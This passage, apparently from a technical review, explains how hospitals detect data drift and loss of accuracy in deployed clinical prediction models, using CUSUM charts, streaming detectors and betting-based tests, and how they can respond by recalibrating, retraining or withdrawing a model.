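In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied maximum mean discrepancy to the scores of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals.

Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, the monitor detected changes in how often doctors ordered both BNP, a blood test for heart failure, and D-dimer, a blood test for clots. These changes in ordering therefore affected the scores more than the new troponin test did.

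The detected changes coincided with losses of accuracy, which were largest in certain patient groups. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and after the BNP change it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The published error margins come from refitting the model five times, so they may understate the uncertainty for small groups.

Whether a model appears to have got worse can depend on the measure. When the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC for patients under 65 rose by 0.07. For the same patients, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity, fell by 0.26.

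Detecting a shift also depended on the length of the period compared. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Identifying which inputs have shifted does not explain a decline in accuracy. At the VA, removing the shifted inputs did not reduce the decline.

### Drift and accuracy in medical images

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of drift without an obvious loss of accuracy. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that looks for 14 findings. The monitor detected the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, but the AUROC averaged over all findings hardly changed. An average can hide a loss on one finding, and in the study's simulations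 the figures for single findings varied more than the averages. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could also have hidden errors.

The monitor was more sensitive to changes in some patient groups than in others. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images in each sample, it missed even a 50% increase in male patients. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

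Kore and colleagues argue that input monitoring is useful even to a hospital that already checks accuracy by hand. Suppose nine in ten of a hospital's patients are men, so it reviews the cases of 90 men and 10 women each month, and the system is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The hospital will measure an error rate of 9.2%. If nine in ten patients are later women, the true rate will be 18.8%, but the hospital will still measure 9.2% if it keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women. If it also tracked the share of women among its patients, it would know to change its sample.

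At Massachusetts General Hospital, the drift score rose in spring 2020 and stayed high. The AUROC for an enlarged heart fell and stayed low. It was within its normal range in 71% of windows before the alarm and 5% afterwards. The AUROC for lung opacity improved, while for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) it was within its normal range in every window. Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high drift score is a sensitive but not a specific sign of changed performance. All the windows with a drift score above 10 came after the state of emergency began, and neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, so the study is closer to one observed event than to hundreds.

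The image data suggested a cause for the drop in performance on enlarged hearts. By mid-2020, the share of X-rays taken with the beam passing front to back had risen from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger on these images, which makes an enlarged heart harder to identify. A hospital that recorded only the overall drift score would have missed this possible cause.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested more directly whether alarms indicate harm. They applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur and noise at three strengths, to 2,000 chest X-rays and ran two published models on them. A monitor that tracked the models' internal summaries of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one that tracked their raw scores did so in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

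The researchers then altered each model's internal summaries in ways that did not affect the output of its last step, so the scores stayed the same. In all six of these tests, the monitor of the summaries raised an alarm and the monitor of the scores did not. An alarm can therefore correctly detect a statistical change that has no effect on the system's predictions.

No single signal forecast every kind of harm. The shift in average predicted probability best forecast the rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a forecast that used the average rise from other kinds of image change. For loss of AUROC, the same signal did worse than that simple forecast, and the monitor of the internal summaries did better. Both models ranked patients less well than the researchers had required in advance,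 but two better models showed the same difference between which changes were detectable and which were harmful.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports that drift coincided with worse performance in a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The model's AUROC was lower whenever the images came from a new manufacturer, age group or department. The monitor detected the new manufacturer and age groups clearly, but the new department only marginally. These were sudden switches to unfamiliar images, whereas a hospital may replace one machine at a time.

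Together, the imaging studies support checking a system's accuracy on a labelled sample after an alarm, but not retraining it or switching it off because of the alarm alone.

### Several hospitals using one system

When several hospitals share a system, pooling their data can hide a change at one of them. If four hospitals of equal size each flag 20% of patients and one of them starts to flag 30%, the pooled rate rises only to 22.5%.

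Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated drift in the output of a model that predicts whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. They divided the model's predictions among four simulated sites, inserted artificial changes into the probabilities and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to look for them. One scheme pooled the predictions from all the sites, and another compared each site's predictions with its own earlier ones.

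| | Pooled monitoring | Each site against its own past |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changed batches detected | 55% | 86% |
| Share of unchanged batches with a false alarm | 7% | 14% |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The F1 score combines the share of changes detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Separate monitoring scored higher but doubled the false-alarm rate, and in a network with four monitors, false alarms from all four need investigating.

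A new site has no past data to use as a reference, so the researchers started with the pooled reference and gradually blended in the site's own predictions, but only while the test found no drift. This method had an F1 score of 0.74. A slow decline could still enter the reference if each step were too small to trigger the test.

The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy, because the researchers changed the probabilities directly and did not measure whether predictions became worse. It was also small, with 300 test predictions in total and only 11 and 14 reference predictions at two of the sites. Monitoring each site separately helps detect local changes, but a site with so few predictions may have to wait a long time before any test on its scores is informative.

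## Detecting changes in accuracy once outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, the deploying organisation can measure accuracy directly, but it still has to distinguish a lasting decline from an unlucky month. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, borrow two terms from hospital quality control. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter in any system. For example, the specification for a blood-pressure predictor may allow it to be off by more than 5 mmHg in one case in twenty. Special-cause variation is an unexpected change in the system, such as when a new guideline for treating low blood pressure alters the link between a patient's medication and later readings. A monitor should raise an alarm only for special causes.

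### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits marking its normal range. Suppose the example ward scores 1,000 patients a week and expects 100 deteriorations. If every flagged patient has a 30% risk and every other patient 5%, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 800 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 8.9. A week with 110 deteriorations then has a standardised error of (110 − 100) / 8.9 = 1.1. The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, evaluates each week separately and usually raises an alarm when the error exceeds 3. It catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow decline in which no single week's error exceeds 3.

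The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small errors in the same direction:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the standardised error in week t, and k is an allowance subtracted every week so that ordinary scatter does not accumulate. The sum never falls below zero, so a good spell cannot hide a later decline. With k = 0.5 and an alarm when S reaches 4, six weeks might look like this:

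| Week | Standardised error x(t) | x(t) − 0.5 | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The alarm comes in week six, although no single week is even two standard deviations from normal. A second sum with the signs reversed would detect when the system overestimates risk, as the VA score did.

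Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, explain how to choose the two settings. The allowance k is half the smallest shift that the hospital wants to detect quickly, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The alarm limit depends on the average run length, the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed. For normally distributed errors, a limit of 4 gives an average run length of about 336 weeks, or six and a half years, and a lasting shift of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about eight weeks. A chart based on single weeks would need a limit of 2.75 to give as few false alarms and would take about 25 weeks to detect the same shift. The single-week chart is slightly faster at detecting a sudden jump of three standard deviations.

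Another option is an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives the newest error a fixed weight and older errors progressively less. If the newest error's weight is 0.2, the average reaches 0.91 in week six, just under the usual limit of 0.97.

Hospitals used such charts before they had decision-support systems. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applies them to newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth. Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that an AUROC can be calculated only for a batch of patients, so the chart has to plot one value per batch.

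### Observed and expected outcomes

The same data give a simple measure of calibration, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes. With 110 deteriorations in a week and 100 expected, the ratio is 1.1. If the system were well calibrated, the weekly ratio would still vary by chance, falling between about 0.82 and 1.18 in 95% of weeks, so 1.1 is unremarkable. Over four weeks, with 400 deteriorations expected, the range narrows to between 0.91 and 1.09, and a ratio of 1.1 would be a concern.

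A ratio of 1 for the whole ward can hide errors that cancel out, as in the first section's miscalibrated example, where the ratio was 1.5 for flagged patients and 0.67 for the others. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) therefore sorts patients into fixed risk groups and keeps four running totals for each group: observed outcomes, expected outcomes, the variance due to chance and the number of patients. In simulations with ten groups, the test detected overly extreme predictions (a calibration slope of 0.8) in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. Its false-alarm rate stayed near 5% even when the mix of patients changed. Because the totals accumulate from deployment, the hospital has to restart them each month or quarter to detect recent drift.

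Franck and colleagues use a cumulative sum to check calibration. For each patient, their chart tests whether the outcome fits better with the predicted risk or with a risk that differs by a specified amount, such as a doubling of the odds. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 3 to 7, and doubled odds of 6 to 7 imply a risk of 46%. If the patient deteriorates, the chart adds log(0.46 / 0.30) = 0.43 to the running total. If not, it adds log(0.54 / 0.70) = −0.26. A deterioration in a patient with a predicted risk of 5% adds 0.64, because it is more surprising. The chart needs only predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can use it on a product whose workings are secret. At each step, the method simulates outcomes from the current patients' predicted risks and resets the alarm limit accordingly, so a change in patient mix doesn't cause extra alarms.

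In simulations, a chart updated after each patient ran for an average of 234 patients before a false alarm. When the true odds were double those predicted, it raised an alarm after 37. The predicted risks in the simulations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most hospital patients have low risks and few have bad outcomes, so each patient provides less information and detection takes longer.

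All these methods compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so a treatment that prevents deteriorations can trigger an alarm or conceal a real decline.

### Streaming detectors

Computer scientists have developed their own detectors for data that arrive one case at a time. João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in 2004. It works as follows:

1. After each outcome, update the error rate p, the share of all cases so far that the system has classified wrongly, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of cases.
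2. Remember the values of p and s at the point where p + s was lowest.
3. Give a warning if p + s rises above the remembered p plus two of the remembered standard deviations.
4. Raise an alarm if it rises above the remembered p plus three of them, then start again with new data.

The example ward's system misclassifies 18% of patients. If p + s is lowest after 1,000 patients, s is 1.2 percentage points and the alarm line is 21.6%. If the error rate for new patients then jumps to 28%, the warning would come after about 145 more patients and the alarm after about 340. If the jump came after 10,000 stable patients instead, the alarm would come after about 840 more, because the new errors are averaged with a longer record of the lower error rate.

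DDM can also miss a large loss of sensitivity when the outcome is uncommon, because it tracks the overall error rate. Suppose the system's sensitivity falls from 60% to 30% while false alerts stay the same. It now misses 70 deteriorations per 1,000 patients instead of 40, but the error rate rises only from 18% to 21%. DDM would probably never detect the loss, because 21% is below the alarm line. When the outcome is uncommon, a hospital should apply the detector separately to patients who had the outcome and to those who did not.

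ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, addresses the problem of the long record. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007.

1. Keep a window of recent cases and add each new one to it.
2. Split the window at many different points into an older and a newer part.
3. Compare the average error in the two parts.
4. If any split shows a difference larger than a set bound, discard the older part and report a change. Otherwise let the window grow.

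In the simplest version, the bound is √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where n is the number of cases in the window, δ is the permitted false-alarm probability and 1/m is the sum of 1/(size of the older part) and 1/(size of the newer part). With δ = 5% and 800 older cases, triggering a cut takes a difference of 19 percentage points if there are 200 newer cases, and 12 points if there are 800. Later versions of the bound account for how much the errors vary and need smaller differences. Guan and colleagues describe a related clinical method that applies an adaptive window to calibration error and also selects recent stable data for recalibration.

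### Why repeated testing misleads

If a hospital runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level on a system that has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, and the average number of false alarms is 2.6.

Repeated tests that reuse earlier data are not independent, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, but it still grows. In *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, testing the accumulating data ten times raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 21%. A Bonferroni correction, which allowed 0.5% for each test, lowered the rate to 3%, so it was stricter than necessary to keep the rate at 5%.

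If monitoring has no planned end, the hospital must divide its 5% false-alarm allowance among infinitely many tests. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) examines two ways to do this. One halves the allowance at each test, which leaves almost nothing after a year of weekly tests. The other reduces it in proportion to the square of the number of tests so far, which is better but still wasteful because it ignores the overlap between successive tests.

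### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

A better approach is to design the test so that its guarantee holds every time the data are checked. Such a test can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, patient after patient, that the odds of deterioration are double those predicted. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, doubling the odds gives a risk of 46%. If that patient deteriorates, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.46 / 0.30 = 1.54. If not, it is multiplied by 0.54 / 0.70 = 0.77. When the prediction is right, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.54 + 0.7 × 0.77 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit.

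Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the money in such a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. A hospital that raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks and whenever it stops.

The calibration chart by Franck and colleagues uses the logarithms of the two multipliers as its scores. It differs from the gambler's bet in that its cumulative sum cannot fall below zero, which amounts to giving the gambler a new unit after every losing streak. The chart will therefore raise a false alarm eventually, but it reacts faster to a late change. If every patient has a predicted risk of 30% and the actual odds are double the predicted odds from the start, the gambler typically needs about 52 patients to reach 20 units. If the odds double only after 100 patients with correct predictions, the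 gambler has lost most of the money by then, and the alarm comes about 147 patients after the change.

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this kind of guarantee to a deployed model's risk, meaning its average error on any bounded measure, such as the misclassification rate or the Brier score.

1. Choose a tolerance, the increase in error that the organisation is willing to accept.
2. From labelled validation data, calculate an upper confidence limit for the original error.
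3. After each new outcome or batch of outcomes, calculate a lower confidence limit for the average error since deployment, using a method that is valid at all times simultaneously.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

With an original error of 18%, an upper limit of 20.5% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the method raises an alarm once the hospital can be confident that the error is above 25.5%. The method is designed to ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits consistently harmed accuracy, although this change looks mild to a person.

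The average error rate since deployment can hide a recent drop in accuracy. A system with an 18% error rate for ten months and a 30% rate for the next two has an average of only 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test detects a change. But this no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the guarantee is instead that false alarms are at least 1/δ time points apart on average. With δ = 5%, that is only 20 time points, so frequent checks need a much smaller δ. A successor, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), aims to detect harm sooner while still controlling false alarms.

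Conformal martingales use the same betting principle but don't need a validation error to compare against. The monitor gives each case a score, such as how far the outcome was from the prediction, and ranks it among all earlier scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets on the ranks that have come up most often, so if recent cases keep landing in the top tenth, the gambler's money grows.

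*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) builds a calibration monitor this way. The monitor spreads its initial stake over all possible starting times for a change, which limits the loss during a long stable period. However, new cases join the reference set, so after a while the changed data begin to look normal and the signal fades. The monitor also raises an alarm if calibration improves. Podkopaev and Ramdas object more broadly that conformal martingales react to any departure from a stable stream, whether or not it does harm.

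### What a monitor can afford to detect

For any monitor, reducing false alarms means taking longer to detect real changes. *KAISEN* (2026) examined this trade-off over 48 simulated runs, using a cumulative-sum chart that tracked fairness between patients with commercial insurance and those on Medicaid or without insurance. Stricter alarm limits reduced false alarms but caused the chart to miss some changes altogether. The average delay made this drawback look smaller than it was because it covered only the changes that the chart detected. *KAISEN* recommends no default limit because the choice depends on the clinical harm caused by a delay and the work each false alarm creates.

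The number of labelled outcomes and the detail wanted for each patient group also constrain detection. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients a month, 1% of whom have the outcome, and knows that sensitivity was 60% at validation. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a decline with a single test at the 5% level. Only patients with the outcome count towards sensitivity, and the hospital sees ten a month.

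| Decline to detect | Patients with the outcome needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 40%, all patients | About 37 | 4 months |
| From 60% to 50%, all patients | About 150 | 15 months |
| From 60% to 50%, in a group with a tenth of patients | About 150 | 12½ years |
| The same, as one of ten groups tested at 0.5% each | About 280 | 23 years |

The hospital can therefore promise to detect a large decline across all patients within a few months, but not a moderate one in a small group. To do better, it could use a more common outcome, test fewer groups or accept more false alarms. Better statistics can shorten the wait somewhat, but no method can fully make up for having so few outcomes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that shrinks as the increase in average error grows.

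The wait for outcomes to become final adds to these figures. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a monitor in a mental-health setting, where the outcome was whether a person sought treatment. The monitor raised an alarm shortly after positive predictive value began to fall if outcomes were available at once, several steps later if they took a week, and not at all if they took a month. It raised no alarm in the last case partly because the simulation covered only about 33 days, but an agency that must wait two years for rearrest data faces the same problem.

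### How the methods compare

Farran compared his monitor with seven streaming detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows four of the methods. Abrupt changes affected all the inputs at once, while local changes began in part of the data and spread. Delays are measured in number of cases and include only the changes that were detected.

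| Method | False alarm before the change | Abrupt change: detected, delay | Local change: detected, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's monitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 70 |

ADWIN had the fewest false alarms and detected the largest share of changes. Farran points out that its bound on false alarms applies to each window separately rather than to the whole stream, so they can accumulate in streams longer than the 2,500 stable cases in this test. The Page–Hinkley result reflects the settings used more than the method itself. Franck and colleagues show that the method is mathematically the same as a cumulative sum, but Farran ran all the streaming detectors with their software defaults, which ignore how much the errors in a particular stream normally vary.

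ADWIN did worse in *What Changed?* (2026), where it missed 60% of the changes in one standard set of artificial streams. DDM missed 5% of changes overall but had a false-alarm score of 0.65, compared with ADWIN's 0.18. The researchers also looked for a setting of each detector that gave no false alarms on stable data. They found none for DDM, and the only one they found for Page–Hinkley missed every change in that set of streams. A betting test had no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect changes. These results come from only ten random repetitions, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than Ville's theorem.

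The ranking of detectors can also depend on the model they monitor. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran three detectors on the errors of three models given the same gradually changing data. On a score combining false alarms, delay and missed changes, DDM came first with one model and last with another, where its average interval between false alarms fell from about 238,000 cases to 1,400. In a wider test of ten detectors on 16 datasets, gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones, which is a problem for hospitals where practice changes slowly.

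Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets into which they inserted changes. Three less familiar methods, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, did best. Detectors performed markedly better with settings tuned on the other datasets than with the defaults. The researchers first shuffled the records so that the only changes would be the ones they inserted. Shuffling also removed seasonal patterns of the kind that cause false alarms in a hospital.

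None of these comparisons used patient outcomes that treatment had altered or that arrived months late, so they are a poor basis for choosing one detector for every hospital. They support testing a detector on the hospital's own past data, including a stable period, before relying on its alarms. For a system whose outcomes arrive in monthly batches, a cumulative sum of observed minus expected outcomes is a sensible default, because staff can check the arithmetic and adjust the alarm limit to the normal variation. A betting test is preferable where a false alarm would have serious consequences, such as taking a useful system out of service.

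### The case for making valid tests standard

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests. By "statistically valid" they mean methods with explicit limits on error rates, stated assumptions and reproducible results. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in reporting, so the figure measures published plans and could understate how much monitoring takes place.

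Under their scheme, the hospital first tests whether the data have changed, including the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If they have, it runs one or both of two performance tests. A degradation test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin since deployment, and a specification test checks whether it is now below a fixed minimum. Leaving aside chance variation, a system that started at 90% and fell to 84% would fail a degradation test with a margin of 5 points but pass a specification test with a minimum of 80%. Another test checks whether errors have become concentrated in certain kinds of patient while average accuracy has stayed the same.

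Dolin and colleagues consider three alternatives to their own proposal. Continual learning updates the model with each new batch of data, but it needs frequent labels and leaves auditors with a constantly changing product. Bayesian change-point detection gives the probability that a change has occurred, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal martingales assume that cases would be interchangeable if nothing had changed, which is doubtful when patients share wards, doctors and seasons. This last objection partly applies to their own proposal, which assumes that cases are independent and alike within each period. They acknowledge this, and they do not cover the causes of a decline or generative systems such as chatbots. They also accept that no hospital can combine few false alarms, quick detection, few labels and fine subgroup detail.

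Dolin and colleagues argue most convincingly that the hospital should set the measure, the margin and the false-alarm rate before it sees the results. Otherwise a manager who dislikes an alarm can dismiss it as chance. But the two-stage order is hard to justify once outcomes are available, because the hospital could test accuracy straight away. The basic tests also compare two periods only once, so a hospital that repeats them every month needs one of the corrections or betting methods described above. Dolin and colleagues mention such methods but do not build them into their main tests.

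A more serious difficulty is that both tests presume the system is still good enough unless the data show otherwise. Dolin and colleagues recommend the degradation test for demonstrating sustained performance, but failing to detect a decline does not demonstrate that performance has held. Suppose a small hospital has 15 patients with the outcome and tests whether sensitivity has fallen below 60%. If it has fallen to 40%, a test at the 5% level will miss the decline about six times in ten, and the hospital will then record a valid test with no alarm. To demonstrate that the system still works, the hospital would have to reverse the test and show that sensitivity is above an acceptable minimum. With only 15 such patients it would rarely succeed, even if the system had not changed, but it would know that it lacked the evidence.

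## Correcting, restricting or withdrawing a system after an alarm

Staff are usually still using a system when a monitoring alarm goes off, so the deploying organisation has to limit any harm while it looks for the cause. A workable sequence has seven steps.

1. Confirm the data. Recompute some scores from the raw records, and check that the outcomes behind the alarm are final and follow the same definition as before.
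2. Find the cause.
3. Judge the harm, and suspend the system at once if the harm may be serious.
4. Choose the least intrusive response that deals with the cause.
5. Test the changed system silently, so that it scores real cases but nobody sees the output.
6. Release it, at first in one ward or courtroom, and give the monitor a new reference period.
7. Keep the old version ready to run.

### Finding the cause and judging the harm

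Rotalinti and colleagues suggest looking first for a loss of performance, then for changes in patients or measurements, and last for changes in labels. Labels should arguably be checked earlier, because the check takes little effort and a new label definition can look like a decline in performance, as the sepsis figures from Mass General Brigham showed.

The same review lists the speed, size, cause and impact of drift as criteria for judging harm. A sudden, large change in a triage system may justify immediate suspension, while a slow, small one can wait for a scheduled recalibration. The size of a change is easier to judge in numbers of patients. If the example ward's sensitivity falls from 60% to 40%, the system misses 20 more deteriorating patients in every 1,000. If false alerts rise from 140 to 180 instead, nurses make 40 more unnecessary visits.

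Suspension also has a drawback, since the weakened alert still detects 40 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate. The hospital should therefore compare the faulty system with what staff would do without it, as well as with its past accuracy.

### Repairing a feed or moving the threshold

| Response | When it fits | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a data feed | Inputs are missing, late or in the wrong unit | Any real change in patients or care |
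| Move the threshold | Too many or too few alerts, but sound ranking | Wrong stated risks |
| Recalibrate | Wrong stated risks, but sound ranking | Poor ranking |
| Retrain | Ranking has worsened | Faulty labels and outcomes that treatment has changed |
| Restrict use | The failure affects one group, site or machine | People outside the limits lose the system's help |
| Withdraw | Harm outweighs benefit, or nobody can find a repair | Staff need another way to find people at risk |

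Repairs to the data feed come first because recalibrating on faulty data would build the fault into the system. If a hospital recalibrates while its creatinine results are arriving in the wrong unit, the recalibrated system will be wrong as soon as someone fixes the unit.

Moving the threshold means changing a single setting. After the mammography software update that tripled recall rates, the remedy was a new threshold for the new version. But Rotalinti and colleagues class a new threshold as a change to the model itself, with a large effect on safety, so it needs testing like any other update.

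### A worked recalibration

Suppose the example ward's patients become healthier, so that only 6% deteriorate, but the system still predicts an average risk of 10%. The simplest recalibration changes only the intercept, the constant that a logistic regression adds to its weighted inputs. The resulting sum is the log-odds of the predicted risk p, ln(p / (1 − p)).

- A risk of 10% has log-odds of ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20.
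- A risk of 6% has log-odds of ln(0.06 / 0.94) = −2.75.
- The shift is therefore about −0.55, which multiplies every patient's odds by (6/94) / (10/90) = 0.57.

This is exact only if all patients have the same risk. If the 200 flagged patients each have a predicted risk of 30% and the other 800 have 5%, the shift produces risks of 19.8% and 2.9%, which average 6.3% instead of 6%. Software therefore searches for the shift that gives the correct average. Here it is −0.61, which produces risks of 18.9% and 2.8%, or 38 + 22 = 60 expected deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

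Correcting the intercept does not change how patients rank by predicted risk, so the AUROC stays the same. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports a real case in which the intercept moved from −2.465 to −3.119 and the AUROC went from 0.694 to 0.695. But the number of alerts can change. If the ward flags everyone above 20%, patients whose predicted risk has dropped from 30% to 18.9% no longer trigger an alert. The ward has to decide whether it still wants to see these patients, and lower the threshold if it does.

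An intercept shift also cannot correct the spread of the predictions. Suppose the 60 deteriorations are split evenly, with 30 among the flagged patients and 30 among the others. The true risks are then 15% and 3.75%, so the shifted predictions are too high for the first group and too low for the second. Recalibrating the slope as well fixes both:

new log-odds = −1.12 + 0.72 × old log-odds

Even this does not change how the system ranks patients by risk. If a new drug has made heart failure less dangerous, patients with heart failure will still rank too high, and only new weights can correct their ranking.

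### Recalibration or retraining

*Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction, points out that the choice between recalibrating and retraining also depends on how much data the hospital has. Retraining, which estimates new weights, needs much more data. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it in several ways on 10,948 later patients, testing each version on the next group.

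| Strategy | Updated every quarter: Brier score, AUROC, calibration slope | Updated every two years: Brier score, AUROC, calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118, 0.603, 0.79 | 0.118, 0.603, 0.79 |
| Shift the intercept | 0.113, 0.605, 0.76 | 0.114, 0.605, 0.76 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113, 0.601, 0.77 | 0.114, 0.605, 0.80 |
| Retrain | 0.118, 0.570, 0.02 | 0.114, 0.601, 0.57 |

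Retraining every quarter was no better than leaving the model unchanged on the Brier score and worse on the other two measures. It had to estimate 15 numbers from about 60 deaths, whereas an intercept shift estimates one. With two years of data per update, retraining nearly caught up. Quarterly retraining also improved when each update added seven older quarters of data to the new one. The comparison makes frequent updating of every kind look better than it would be in practice, because it used each quarter's one-year outcomes to update the model for the next quarter. A real transplant programme would have to wait a year for those outcomes.

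Re-estimating a model's weights with too little data can make individual weights unreliable, as the lung-surgery study shows. Its original model treated a thoracotomy, which opens the chest, as raising the risk of complications, but after the researchers re-estimated the weights, the operation appeared to lower it. The AUROC rose only to 0.703, an increase well within the margin of error.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes several models for predicting acute kidney injury, which researchers fitted to VA admissions from 2003 and followed until 2012. Their AUROC stayed around 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated risk as the share of admissions with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Models that show this pattern need recalibration.

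*Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compared two policies for updating a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, using 90,295 VA procedures over six years. One policy retrained the model every year, five times in total. The other used calibration monitoring to determine when and how to update, which led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The ratio of observed to expected injuries was 0.75 for the original model, 0.94 with annual retraining and 1.01 with monitoring. The VA can use such a model to compare its 18 regions. The original model made most of them look better than expected, while both updated versions showed 16 performing as expected and two getting worse. Because the policies differed in both timing and method, the study cannot show how much of the advantage of monitoring came from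 recalibrating rather than retraining.

Retraining works better with plenty of data. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* followed kidney injury in 141,696 hospital patients from 2010 to 2017, and retraining on newer samples improved the models in nearly every case. Combining a model trained on old data with one trained on new data improved performance further. In a simulation at a children's emergency department, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a Brier score of 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. Weekly retraining is possible there because the outcome, admission to hospital, is known soon after the patient arrives. But the comparison was with no retraining, so simple recalibration might have achieved much of the gain.

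On this evidence, a hospital with a few dozen outcomes per update should recalibrate its model rather than retrain it. Retraining makes sense when the model has clearly become worse at ranking patients by risk and the hospital has enough outcomes to estimate every weight. The hospital should preferably retrain on the old and new records together.

Either kind of update can help some patients more than others. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models that predict complications after surgery across 1.6 million VA operations, recalibrating whenever a detector signalled that overall calibration had worsened. The updates narrowed some gaps in performance between Black and White patients and between women and men, but widened others. A hospital should therefore check performance in each group before it releases an update, even if the average has improved.

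### When retraining makes treated patients look safe

Retraining a system on outcomes it has already changed can reverse its ranking of patients by risk. Suppose that, without treatment, 30% of patients with low blood pressure and 20% of patients with confusion would deteriorate. The system flags only the first group, and treatment cuts their rate to 12%. A model retrained on these records will estimate the two groups' risks at 12% and 20%, rank the confused patients higher, and direct staff away from the patients in greater danger without treatment.

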